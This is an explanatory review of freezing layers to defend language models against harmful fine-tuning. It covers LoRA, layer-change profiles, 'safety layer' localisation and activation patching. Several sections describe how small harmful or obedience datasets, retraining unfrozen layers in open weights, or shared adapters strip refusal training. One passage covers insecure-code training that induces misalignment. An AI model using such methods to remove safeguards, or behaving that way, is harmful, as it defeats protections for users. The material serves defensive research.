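# Layer-selective updating as a defense against harmful fine-tuning

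## Harmful fine-tuning and who can enforce a frozen layer

Layer-selective updating means training a language model further while holding some of its layers fixed, or nearly fixed. Engineers use it to save memory and to limit how much the model loses of its earlier skills. Safety researchers have also proposed it as a defense against harmful fine-tuning. Developers train chat models to refuse requests for dangerous help, but a small amount of further training can remove those refusals. If refusal depends on particular layers, a defender might preserve it by keeping those layers unchanged.

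Harmful fine-tuning is further training that, deliberately or accidentally, makes a model comply with requests it used to refuse. Whether freezing layers can prevent this depends partly on how refusal works inside the network. It also depends on who runs the training, because that person decides which layers stay frozen.

### Layers and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Nearly all current models are transformers, which turn each token into a list of numbers, pass those lists through a stack of similarly built blocks called layers, and convert the result into a score for every possible next token. Layer numbers start at 0 at the input, so a "lower" layer is one nearer the input. GPT-3 (2020) has 96 layers.

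Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, for instance from a noun to a later pronoun. The second part, a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), then processes each position separately. In the account that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, give of this design, all layers communicate through one running internal state, the residual stream. Both parts of a layer read from the stream and add their results back into it. If x_l is the state entering layer l, then

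x_(l+1) = x_l + a_l + p_l

where a_l is the output of attention and p_l is the output of the MLP. At the top of the stack, the stream is the sum of the original token's numbers and everything the layers have added.

Freezing a layer's weights does not guarantee fixed behavior, because the layers around it can still change. Information written into the residual stream stays there unless another layer removes it, and Elhage and colleagues report hints that some components do this by writing the negative of what they read. A retrained layer above the frozen one can therefore cancel or ignore its contribution, and a retrained layer below can change the input it receives.

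### Refusal training

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, so developers train it further to make it helpful and harmless. In instruction tuning, the model learns from example requests paired with good answers, some of which are refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, training rewards the kinds of answers that people rated highly. In direct preference optimization, the model learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), a study of how ordinary fine-tuning damages refusals, starts from models aligned by this last method or by supervised examples.

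All of these methods adjust the same weights that the model's other abilities depend on, so there is no separate refusal module that a developer could lock. They change how likely the model is to give one kind of answer over another. After a question about robbing a bank, for example, "I can't" becomes far more likely than the first step of a plan.

Researchers mainly measure the result by the refusal rate, which is the share of harmful prompts that a model explicitly declines, and the harmful score, which is the share of outputs that a safety classifier rates unsafe. The two do not add up to 100%, since a model can dodge a question harmlessly without declining it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, compared the two measures on 91,090 answers to harmful prompts and found that they disagreed on about a tenth. In most of these cases, the classifier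 rated the answer safe although it contained no explicit refusal.

### How fine-tuning and LoRA change weights

Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of requests and answers. The training program computes a loss, which is high when the model gives the supplied answers a low probability. For each weight θ it then computes a gradient g, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose, and moves the weight a little the other way:

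θ := θ − η g

The learning rate η sets the step size. The standard form of this loss has no term for refusal, so if the data contain no refusals, nothing in the objective rewards the model for continuing to refuse.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which is expensive for a large model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the cheaper method that most of the experiments on this subject use. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves each original weight matrix W_0 as it is and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

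W = W_0 + BA

If W_0 is 1,000 by 1,000, it holds a million numbers. If B is 1,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 1,000, training changes only 16,000 numbers. B starts at zero, so the model's behavior is unchanged when training begins.

The word "frozen" in LoRA papers can mislead here because it describes W_0, while the model computes with W = W_0 + BA, which changes during training. If an entry of W_0 is 0.80 and training brings the matching entry of BA to −0.30, the layer multiplies by 0.50, even though the stored value is still 0.80. To keep a layer's W fixed, as the defense requires, the person running the LoRA job also has to leave that layer without a trainable B and A.

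### Freezing as a masked update

Freezing a layer adds one factor to the update rule. Write θ_l for the parameters of layer l and g_l for their gradient. Then

θ_l := θ_l − η m_l g_l

where the mask m_l is 1 if layer l may train and 0 if it may not. Take a toy model with three layers of one parameter each, a learning rate of 0.1, and a mask that freezes layer 1:

| Layer | θ before | g | θ after, no mask | m | θ after, masked |
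|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 1 | −0.20 | −1.0 | −0.10 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 |

Layers 0 and 2 continue to train while layer 1 stays frozen. One step lowers the loss by approximately η times the sum of m_l g_l², which is 0.1 × (4 + 1 + 0.25) = 0.525 without the mask and 0.425 with it. The freeze therefore removes about a fifth of the step's progress in fitting the training data. On the next step, the program computes new gradients for layers 0 and 2 with layer 1 unchanged. If the data train the model to comply with harmful requests, updates to these two layers keep pushing it toward compliance. The defense works only if those updates cannot produce compliance while layer 1 is frozen, which has to be tested by experiment.

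The technique is old and has nothing to do with safety. Hu and colleagues describe updating some layers while freezing others as a simple variant of ordinary fine-tuning, and one of their comparison methods trains only the last two layers of GPT-2.

### A few examples are enough

Harmful fine-tuning became a research field because of a finding in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. OpenAI ran the training for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so they could only upload data and choose the number of passes over it. They had the weights for Llama-2-7b-Chat and trained all of them. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests and counted the answers that GPT-4, acting as judge, gave the worst possible score.

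| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 explicitly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 10 examples of obedience with no harmful content | 0% → up to 87.3% | 0% → up to 72.1% |
| Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. The ten-example job on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than 20 cents. The Alpaca result is more awkward for a provider because an ordinary customer might bring similar data.

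Both models are now obsolete, but studies from 2026 find the same weakness in newer ones. Lee and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on 100 harmful examples for six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. Explicit refusal fell from at least 91% of harmful prompts to at most 6%. The broadest evidence on benign data comes from *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of them. When asked for help robbing a bank, Llama-3.1-8B provided a plan after training on Alpaca but still refused after the same amount of training on school mathematics problems.

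That contrast holds fairly well across their grid. General instruction data usually weakened refusal, while mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly did not, although the mathematics problems did in one model, OLMo-2-13B. Runs with the same model and dataset but different random seeds differed by as much as 26 points in harmful compliance, so a customer can't rely on a check of one run to establish that the next is safe. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey with its own experiments, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found that purely benign samples can compromise a model's safety training. The 2026 experiments use open models, the largest in Cao and colleagues' grid having 32 billion parameters, so they are weaker evidence about the leading commercial systems.

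### Accident and attack

An attacker can fine-tune a model to remove its refusals. A customer can accidentally cause the same damage with data that are harmless or contain a few harmful examples that nobody noticed.

A provider cannot reliably identify harmful fine-tuning jobs by reading the data. Qi and colleagues report that OpenAI's moderation of fine-tuning data, as it stood in 2023, flagged none of their 100 explicitly harmful examples. A GPT-4 judge flagged all 100, so better screening was possible. But it passed all ten obedience examples, which did nearly as much damage to GPT-3.5 Turbo. They also point out that an attacker could search for the wholly benign datasets that erode refusals the most.

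When harmful fine-tuning is accidental, chance sets the number of harmful examples in the data, and nobody adjusts the data to get around a defense. An attacker chooses that number, can learn which layers are frozen, and can try again after a failure. A defense may therefore be worth having against accidents but close to useless against attackers, which is roughly what Lee and colleagues conclude about freezing.

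### Who runs the training

The mask m is a setting in a training program, not a property of the weights, so it restricts only the person who runs that program. This gives three cases.

In a fine-tuning service, the provider trains the model on customers' data and keeps the weights. According to a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2024), users update the model through an interface without access to its parameters. A customer therefore cannot unfreeze a layer by setting m_l back to 1. The mask restricts which layers can change, but the customer supplies the data that determine the gradients, and so can still influence what the model learns. This helps explain why the brief places the risk of such services closer to that of open models.

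Besides using the mask, the provider can screen uploads, test the finished model before serving it, or mix refusal examples into the customer's data. When Qi and colleagues added 100 refusal examples to their 100 harmful ones, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers that received the worst score was 23.0%, compared with 91.8% without the refusal examples. This was still far above the 1.8% measured before fine-tuning.

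OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, a large one of this kind. According to *Deprecations*, the company's list of product retirements, OpenAI stopped accepting new organizations on May 7, 2026, and existing customers will no longer be able to start jobs from January 6, 2027. Models they have already fine-tuned will run until OpenAI retires the underlying base models. The page covers only OpenAI, and any party that runs training on another's data has the same kind of control.

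In the intermediate case, a partially protected release, the developer publishes a model in which most weights can be trained and a small part is meant to stay locked. The downloader picks the data, optimizer and training program for everything else. *Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines this setting and lists freezing, encryption and entangling the protected part with the rest of the network as ways to lock it. Freezing is not enough by itself, because a downloader who can write to a parameter can train it, so something else has to prevent the writing. The paper also excludes attackers who delete, bypass, replace or retrain the protected part, on the grounds that this takes far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. The value of a locked component depends heavily on that assumption.

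A developer cannot enforce a frozen layer after a full open-weight release. Suppose the developer of the toy model publishes its three parameters after the masked step: 0.30, −0.20 and 0.95. The file contains those numbers but not the mask m. A downloader can write a new training program that sets m_1 to 1. If the gradient at layer 1 is still −1.0, the next step moves that parameter to −0.10. Nothing in the file prevents this, and the downloader could ignore a note saying "do not train layer 1".

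The developer also cannot take the file back. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI withdrew a flawed update to its hosted GPT-4o model in April 2025, but cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. They count thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and they hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. OpenAI planned for this possibility. In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, from August 2025, its researchers maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss to see how dangerous it could become in biology and cybersecurity. A developer who wants protection to survive such a release has to build it into the values of the weights, so that retraining them becomes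 slow or expensive.

The mask also doesn't constrain finished adapters, because the developer's rules apply only to its own training runs. Li and colleagues list these adapters as a separate route of attack, in which someone trains a LoRA adapter elsewhere and posts it on a sharing site, and other people merge it into their own copies of the model.

After an open release, freezing layers is still useful to developers who want to keep the model's refusals. A company building a tutoring assistant, for example, has good reason to keep them, and because it runs its own training, it can freeze the layers itself without outside enforcement. It still has to work out which layers to freeze and how much the model can then learn from the tutoring data.

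## Measuring where fine-tuning changes a model

To choose which layers to freeze, a defender might fine-tune a model once and see which layers changed most. If the new behavior depends on those layers, freezing them should prevent it. As Billa notes in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026), engineers often freeze the lower layers, or add LoRA matrices only to the upper ones, on the similar assumption that some layers consistently change more than others. The upper layers usually do change most, but a layer can change a lot without mattering much to the new behavior, and training often works better in layers that change less when every layer is trained.

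### Weights, representations and causal importance

The simplest measurement compares the stored weights. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, take the four attention matrices in each layer before and after training and compute

ΔW_l = √( Σ ‖W_after − W_before‖² )

where the sum runs over the four matrices and ‖·‖² adds up the squares of all the entries. This gives the distance that training moved the attention weights in layer l. It leaves out the MLPs, which hold most of the weights in a typical transformer, and it does not show what the movement did. Suppose a toy model multiplies its input by 0.1 in one layer and by 10 in the next, so that an input of 1 gives an output of 1. Adding 0.05 to the first weight raises the output to 1.5, while adding 0.05 to the second raises it only to 1.005. The two weight changes are the same size, but one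 has a hundred times the effect.

A second kind of measurement compares representations, meaning the numbers in the residual stream after a given layer. The researcher runs the same prompts through both models and puts the resulting states into two matrices, X for the original model and Y for the fine-tuned one. Comparing them entry by entry would be misleading, because a network can hold the same information in a rotated arrangement. Procrustes distance therefore centers both matrices, scales them to the same size, rotates Y to fit X as closely as possible, and measures the remaining gap:

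d = min over R of ‖X − YR‖

Here R can be any rotation or reflection. A distance of 0 means the two sets of states are identical apart from a rotation or reflection, and √2 means they are essentially unrelated.

CKA, short for centered kernel alignment, avoids the fitting step. For each model it builds a table K of how similar the states are for every pair of prompts, then compares the two centered tables:

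CKA = tr(K_X K_Y) / √( tr(K_X²) tr(K_Y²) )

A CKA of 1 means the pattern of similarities is the same in both models, so researchers often use 1 − CKA to measure the amount of change.

Both measures can miss important changes. If fine-tuning swapped the first and second numbers in every state, both would show no change, although a later layer that reads the first number would receive a different value. A change along one narrow direction may also barely affect either measure, even if a behavior depends on that direction. Representation changes also accumulate across layers, because the residual stream at any layer includes everything earlier layers have added. If fine-tuning makes each of three layers add an extra 1 in the same direction, the gap between the models is 1, then 2, then 3, so the profile rises toward the output although each layer changed by the same amount.

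Causal importance requires an intervention: change something inside the model and see whether the answer changes. A model has too many internal connections to test each one separately, so Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, use an estimate called Edge Attribution Patching. They take a prompt such as the film review "a sometimes tedious film" and make a corrupted copy with "tedious" masked out. For a connection from component u to a later component v, the score is

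S(u→v) = | average of g_v · d |

where d is the change in v's input when u's contribution comes from the corrupted prompt. The gradient g_v measures how strongly v's input affects the model's preference for the right answer over the best wrong one. A high score means that the connection carries information the answer depends on.

The formula is a linear approximation, so Li and colleagues checked it by actually replacing the contributions. Replacing the 400 highest-scoring connections cut task performance by 79–86%, compared with 44–67% for 400 random connections. The higher-scoring connections were therefore more important, though replacing random ones also did a lot of damage.

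### The upper layers usually change most

Zhao and colleagues found that the weight change in OLMo-2-13B was about 0.05 in the early layers, rose steadily after the midpoint, and passed 0.10 in the last layer. Fine-tuning therefore changed the later layers more, but it was not confined to a few layers, since the early layers changed about half as much as the last one. The representations changed more abruptly: when they compared the published base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo-2-32B, CKA stayed above 0.98 until about layer 56 of 64 and then fell to about 0.94.

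Billa provides the broadest evidence, from 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. For each run, Billa measures change at seven depths and fits a straight line through the seven points. A positive slope means change grows toward the output. The slope was positive in 189 of 190 ordinary runs in the main experiment. Those 190 include 38 runs in which the bottom half of the network was frozen, which almost guarantees a positive slope. But the slope was also positive in all 38 runs with a uniform learning rate and no frozen layers.

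### Is the profile a property of the model?

This pattern might reflect the training procedure more than any difference in what the layers do. Backpropagation computes gradients starting from the output, and the layers nearest the output tend to receive larger updates.

To test this, Billa rescales every layer's update after each training step so that its size is the same small fraction of the size of that layer's weights. The update's direction stays the same. A layer with weights of total size 200 therefore moves four times as far as one of size 50. If larger updates were the whole cause of the slope, this rescaling should remove it.

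In some models it did. The table gives the Procrustes slopes for training on ordinary next-token prediction. In a sequential design, the MLP reads the residual stream after attention has added to it, while in a parallel design both read the same state.

| Model | Design | Ordinary updates | Equalized updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | Sequential | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| GPT-2 medium | Sequential | 0.513 | 0.605 |
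| Pythia-160m | Parallel | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | 0.272 | 0.160 |

Across training objectives, the slope persisted in 10 of 12 cases for sequential models but clearly persisted in only 2 of 8 for parallel ones. This difference between the designs did not hold in larger models. With equalized updates, the slope was 0.099 in OPT-1.3B, which is sequential, and 0.265 in Pythia-1.4B, which is parallel. Billa concludes that the profile reflects both update size and the model's own structure, in proportions that vary with design, objective and scale.

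A slope that remains after differences in update size are removed is still ambiguous, because changes in lower layers carry upward and can make the representations drift further apart in higher layers. The flat result for Pythia-160m shows that this accumulation does not always produce a slope. But the test removes only differences in update size, so it cannot establish that the model learns the new task in its upper layers.

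### Important layers can change little

Li and colleagues measured change and causal importance in the same models. They fully fine-tuned four models, the largest of them Llama-2-7B, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, using two datasets per task. The largest changes, measured by CKA, were in roughly the last tenth of the layers. The causally important connections also clustered in a few layers, but these were often different from the layers whose attention patterns had changed most. Li and colleagues describe the relation between amount of change and causal relevance as weak.

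A layer can be important for a task even if fine-tuning barely changed it, because the importance scores cover everything the fine-tuned model uses for the task, including what it learned in pretraining. For example, a sentiment classifier may depend on a lower layer that could already detect emotional words before fine-tuning, while fine-tuning mostly changes other layers so that the model produces the label in the right format.

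Their follow-up experiment is more relevant to defense. They identified components that two tasks shared, froze them, and fine-tuned the rest of the model on the first task. In all nine combinations tested, the model then did better on the second task than after full fine-tuning, with relative gains of 2% to 84%. So freezing components chosen for their causal role can preserve a skill, at least when the new data are not aimed at destroying it. However, they did not test freezing an equal number of other components, so some of the gain may come from training less of the model.

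### Training one block at a time

Another way to find out where learning can happen is to train some layers, freeze the others, and test the result. Gurses, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *DiaBlo* with the base version of Llama3-8B, which has 32 layers. Their fine-tuning method, also called DiaBlo, divides a weight matrix into a grid of blocks and trains only those on the diagonal. In each of four runs, they applied it to eight consecutive layers, then measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

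| Layers trained | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0–7 | 60.67% |
| 8–15 | 58.92% |
| 16–23 | 40.47% |
| 24–31 | 31.63% |

Applying the method to all the layers gave 67.68% accuracy in a separate experiment. The bottom quarter of the network could therefore achieve most of that accuracy alone, while the top quarter reached less than half of it. Choosing layers by how much they usually change would have led to the worst of the four blocks.

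Zhao and colleagues ran similar experiments with LoRA, keeping the number of trainable parameters nearly constant. In OLMo-2-7B, training only the second fifth of the layers, counting from the input, gave 37.5% on GSM8K, versus 28% with LoRA on every layer. In OLMo-2-1B, training only the top fifth gave 13.5%, versus 19% for all layers. They also divided OLMo-2-13B into ten segments and tested it on ToxiGen, a benchmark about hateful language. Accuracy was 45.0% for the lowest segment, peaked at 47.7% for the fifth, and fell to 38.2% for the one nearest the output.

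The two sets of experiments gave different results for the lowest layers. OLMo-2-13B scored 22% on GSM8K when only the lowest fifth of its layers was trained and 30% when only the middle three fifths were, whereas in Llama3-8B the lowest quarter was the best block to train. The models, adapters and block boundaries all differ, and any of these could explain the discrepancy. Both sets found that the top layers change most when all layers are trained but perform poorly when trained alone.

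Zhao and colleagues also swapped blocks of layers between the base and fine-tuned models. On the MMLU exam benchmark, the swaps they report for OLMo-2-13B changed accuracy by only 0.001 to 0.003, too little to rank the layers.

### Why the two can differ

When every layer trains, how far each one moves depends on the gradient it receives while the others are also changing, whereas training one block alone tests whether that block can produce the behavior with everything else fixed. Layers 24–31 receive the residual stream after 24 frozen layers have processed it. If those layers have not computed an intermediate step in a math problem, the top eight must compute it, and the lower layers can use the result only after it has been generated as text. A change in layers 0–7 passes through 24 more layers that can build on it.

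Gurses and colleagues similarly suggest that early and middle representations contain more adaptable structure. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training only the top layers adjusts the output without changing the reasoning that leads to it. Both explanations fit the scores, but neither group tested the mechanism directly.

A defender who froze layers 24–31 of Llama3-8B because they changed most in a trial run would leave open the two blocks where training worked best. Freezing those two blocks and leaving the top layers trainable may not be safe either. Training a layer to stop refusing may be much easier than training it to do mathematics, so a poor GSM8K score is not evidence that an attacker can't use the top layers.

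Harmful fine-tuning shows a similar gap between where weights move and where behavior can be restored. Lee and colleagues compared attacks with 50 and 100 harmful examples. On all four models whose updates they profiled, the larger dose shifted the weight change deeper into the network, as measured by the mean depth containing three quarters of the update's squared size. They also measured the transition depth, the shallowest measured layer at which copying in the original model's state restores at least half of the recoverable refusal. Its mean did not change, though they sampled only eight layers per model, three to five layers apart, and could have missed a small shift. A defender who tracked only the weight changes would have seen the attack move deeper without learning that the measured recovery point had not.

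### How far a profile carries over

The profile varies a lot with the task. In BERT-base, an older encoder model, Billa measured an average slope of 0.26 for predicting masked words and 1.09 for judging whether one sentence follows another. In eight of nine models, the slope tended to be steeper when the new objective was further from the pretraining objective.

Models differ even more in how concentrated the change is. The last of the seven depths Billa measured accounted for 41% of the total change in BERT-base, 47% in Pythia-160m and 98% in GPT-2 medium. A rule such as "freeze the top tenth of layers" would cover nearly all of the representation change in one model and less than half in another.

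None of these general profiles comes from training a model to refuse or to stop refusing. Billa used Wikipedia text and left out instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Zhao and colleagues chose models without preference training to isolate the effect of supervised examples. These results make it likely that the upper layers will also change most in harmful fine-tuning, but they are weak evidence about which layers refusal depends on.

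The training method matters too. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 coding answers with hidden security flaws. After LoRA training, 3.4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were coherent and misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning on the same data. On the original test prompts, LoRA moved the model's internal states toward a direction associated with misaligned behavior, while full fine-tuning moved them away from it. On a second set of prompts, both methods moved the states away, and full fine-tuning moved them further. The learning rates also differed, so LoRA's low-rank form may not explain the whole contrast. CKA and Procrustes distance measure the amount of change but not its direction, so they would not distinguish movement toward the misaligned direction from movement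 away from it. A provider that profiled a full fine-tuning job could therefore misjudge what a LoRA job on the same data would do.

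## Finding the layers that refusal depends on

Profiles of weight change show where training changes a model, but they do not test which layers refusal depends on. To find those layers, researchers compare how a model processes harmful and harmless prompts, or alter a layer and count how often the model refuses. Many call the layers they find "safety layers", but different methods do not agree on one fixed part of the network. In two closely related Llama models with 8 billion parameters, they pick layers anywhere from 0 to 19.

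### Comparing harmful and harmless prompts

The best-known method comes from Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*. They report that a small set of adjacent layers in the middle of a chat model is crucial for telling malicious questions from normal ones, and they propose freezing those layers during fine-tuning. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, later tried to reproduce the method, which has two stages. The first looks for the depth at which the model begins to treat harmful questions differently:

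1. Run 100 ordinary questions and 100 harmful ones through the model.
2. At every layer, record the residual stream at the last token, from which the model predicts the first word of its answer.
3. Form random pairs of two ordinary questions (normal-normal) and of one ordinary and one harmful question (normal-malicious).
4. At every layer, compare the average angle between the states in each kind of pair.

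The angle comes from the cosine similarity of two states u and v:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A cosine similarity of 1 means the states point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. If both kinds of pair average 0.95 at layer 3, the model is treating harmful questions like any others at that layer. If normal-normal pairs average 0.90 at layer 10 and normal-malicious pairs average 0.60, the angles are about 26° and 53°, a gap of 27°. The normal-normal pairs are needed as a baseline because ordinary questions also differ from each other.

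In all four models that Li, Yao and colleagues studied, the two curves coincide in the first few layers, separate in the middle, and then stay a roughly constant distance apart. The layers where the gap grows are the first estimate of the safety layers. Li, Su and colleagues repeated this step with nine other sets of harmful questions, and the gap opened and leveled off at nearly the same depths. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) reports the same middle-layer gap between ordinary instructions and jailbreak prompts.

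The meaning of the gap is less clear. According to Gahyun Baek's seminar slides on *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, a comparison with pretrained versions of the models suggested that safety layers emerge from alignment training. Lee and colleagues tested for the same distinction by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to separate harmful prompts from benign ones. They measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random benign one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The probe scored 0.946–0.976 in three aligned models and 0.907–0.944 in the base models they were trained from. Pretraining had therefore already supplied most of the information. Alignment training may enlarge the difference between the internal states for harmful and benign prompts without creating the ability to tell them apart.

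The choice of prompts can also inflate a gap. Lee and colleagues found that a classifier using only the words in the prompts separated a common set of harmful requests from Alpaca's ordinary instructions with an AUROC of 0.992. When both kinds of prompt came from one dataset, the score fell to about 0.84. Comparisons that take harmful and ordinary prompts from different datasets may therefore partly measure differences in vocabulary and style.

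### Scaling layers to find the boundaries

A widening gap gives only a rough range of layers, so Li, Yao and colleagues set its boundaries in a second stage. This stage relies on over-refusal, in which safety-trained models tend to decline harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process?" They assume that strengthening the safety layers makes a model more likely to refuse such questions.

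They multiply all the weights in the estimated range by a constant α and count how many of more than 700 harmless prompts the model refuses. Then they extend the range by one layer and count again. With α above 1, adding a safety layer should raise the count, while adding an unrelated layer should dilute the effect and lower the count. For example, if scaling layers 6–11 gave 220 refusals, layers 6–12 gave 250 and layers 6–13 gave 235, the upper boundary would be layer 12. With α below 1, the boundary is instead where refusals are fewest.

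The published bands are:

| Model | Number of layers | Safety layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32 | 6–12 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 32 | 6–14 |
| gemma-2b-it | 18 | 6–11 |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 32 | 11–15 |

Li, Su and colleagues could not reproduce these boundaries, partly because the code that decided whether an answer counted as a refusal was not available. They used two substitutes, a list of refusal phrases for each model and a GPT-4 judge. The judge agreed closely with a human rater, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement. But neither substitute gave the published number of refusals for the unmodified Llama-2 model. For Phi-3, the boundary should lie where refusals are fewest, but this seemed to happen when the range extended to the last layer instead of stopping at layer 15.

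They also found that the choice of harmless prompts changes which layers the search identifies, a result that missing code does not explain. Using the same GPT-4 judge throughout, they repeated the search with two new sets of harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark of over-refusal. The counts for Llama-2 now had several peaks. Across the datasets, the peaks fell at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29 for Llama-2 and at layers 13, 16 and 28 for Llama-3. Gemma's curve was too smooth to give a precise boundary even on the original prompts. A provider following this procedure on Llama-3 could therefore freeze layers 6–13 or layers 6–28, depending on which harmless prompts it used.

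The middle-layer gap is a solid observation, but the exact bands are uncertain because locating them relies on the weak assumption that safety-related layers are adjacent and all affect refusal in the same direction.

### A signed score for each layer

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SLDR*, tested that assumption by scaling one layer at a time. SLDR, short for Selective Layers Recovery and Dynamic Routing, is a method for repairing a model after harmful fine-tuning, and it uses the test to choose which two layers to retrain. For layer l, they multiply the attention and MLP weights by 1 + α, count refusals on harmless prompts with alarming words, and call the count c⁺. They repeat this with 1 − α to get c⁻. The score is

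κ_l = max over α of (c_l⁺(α) − c_l⁻(α)) / α

with α equal to 0.1 or 0.2. They take these two values from *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025), which describes a way to use safety-sensitive layers to filter training data. Here is the calculation for an invented layer:

| α | Refusals at 1 + α | Refusals at 1 − α | Difference | Difference / α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 58 | 38 | 20 | 200 |
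| 0.2 | 62 | 36 | 26 | 130 |

The larger of the last two numbers is 200, so κ = 200. Strengthening a layer makes the model refuse more often if the layer's score is positive and less often if it is negative. Layers with scores near zero have little effect.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the five layers with the largest absolute scores were 13 (+200), 12 (−185), 10 (+180), 8 (−170) and 15 (+135). Layer 12's score corresponds to 37 fewer refusals at α = 0.2. All five layers lie in the middle of the network, roughly where the hidden-state gap appears, but neighboring layers 12 and 13 have opposite effects. If Llama-3-8B behaves similarly, its published band of 6–12 contains layers with opposite effects, and scaling them together measures only their net effect. That may be one reason the replication found several peaks.

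The formula takes the maximum of a layer's ratios, so it records the stronger effect when the ratios are positive but the weaker one when they are negative. A layer with ratios of −250 and −185 scores −185, and a layer with ratios of −300 and +10 would score +10 and look almost neutral. The score also counts refusals of harmless prompts, and a layer that makes the model refuse harmless prompts containing the word "kill" does not necessarily help it refuse real requests for help with violence.

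Zhang and colleagues compared SLDR's layer ranking with three others on the same model. Panacea ranks layers by the size of a weight perturbation optimized for safety, Targeted Vaccine by the gradients that harmful data produce at each layer, and Surgery by a statistic of the attention heads. SLDR's top five layers included two of Panacea's top five and none of Targeted Vaccine's or Surgery's. Its top ten shared four layers with Panacea's, four with Targeted Vaccine's and two with Surgery's. Two random selections of ten layers from 32 would share about three on average, so the top-ten lists agree hardly better than chance.

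### Copying states between models

Scaling a healthy model does not show what harmful fine-tuning breaks. For that, Lee and colleagues copied internal states from an original model into a version damaged by harmful fine-tuning, a technique called activation patching. They followed this procedure:

1. Give both models the same harmful prompt.
2. Choose a layer ℓ and overwrite the damaged model's entire state after that layer with the original model's state.
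3. Let the damaged model's remaining layers process it and choose the next token.
4. Feed that token to both models, and repeat the overwriting for every token of the answer.
5. Count the refusals over many prompts, then repeat for other layers.

With no patch, the damaged model almost never refuses, which gives a floor. Patching after the last layer gives a ceiling, because the original model has then done all the work of the layers. If R(ℓ) is the refusal rate after patching at layer ℓ, the transition depth is

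ℓ* = min { ℓ : R(ℓ) ≥ R_ceiling / 2 }

In Llama-3.1-8B, after an attack with 100 harmful examples, patching at layer 12 restored refusal on at most 5% of prompts. Patching at layer 15 restored it on 77–91% across three training runs, and at layer 18 on 90–93%. Recovery therefore rises sharply within a few layers. The transition depth is layer 15, and it stays the same if the threshold is set at a quarter or three quarters of the ceiling. Copying in the original model's state from an unrelated harmless prompt restored almost no refusals, so recovery depends on how the original model processed the harmful request.

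Lee and colleagues measured transition depth in six models. The table lists the average depths, converted to the nearest layer number. The last column comes from a separate set of three runs per model, also at a dose of 100.

| Model | Number of layers | Smallest dose at which the attack worked | Dose of 100 | Separate runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 12 | 17 | 15, 15, 15 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 32 | 13 | 15 | 15, 15, 15 |
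| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 11 | 16 | 15, 15, 18 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 40 | 15 | 21 | 19, 19, 19 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 18 | 31 | 31, 31, 31 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 48 | 33 | 39 | 36, 40, 40 |

At 100 examples, the depth of the transition ranges from just under half of the network in Tulu to about four fifths in Yi, so a rule such as "protect the middle layers" would not transfer between them. In every model, the transition is also deeper at 100 examples than at the smallest number of examples that worked. A defender who located it after a mild attack would set the boundary too shallow for a stronger one.

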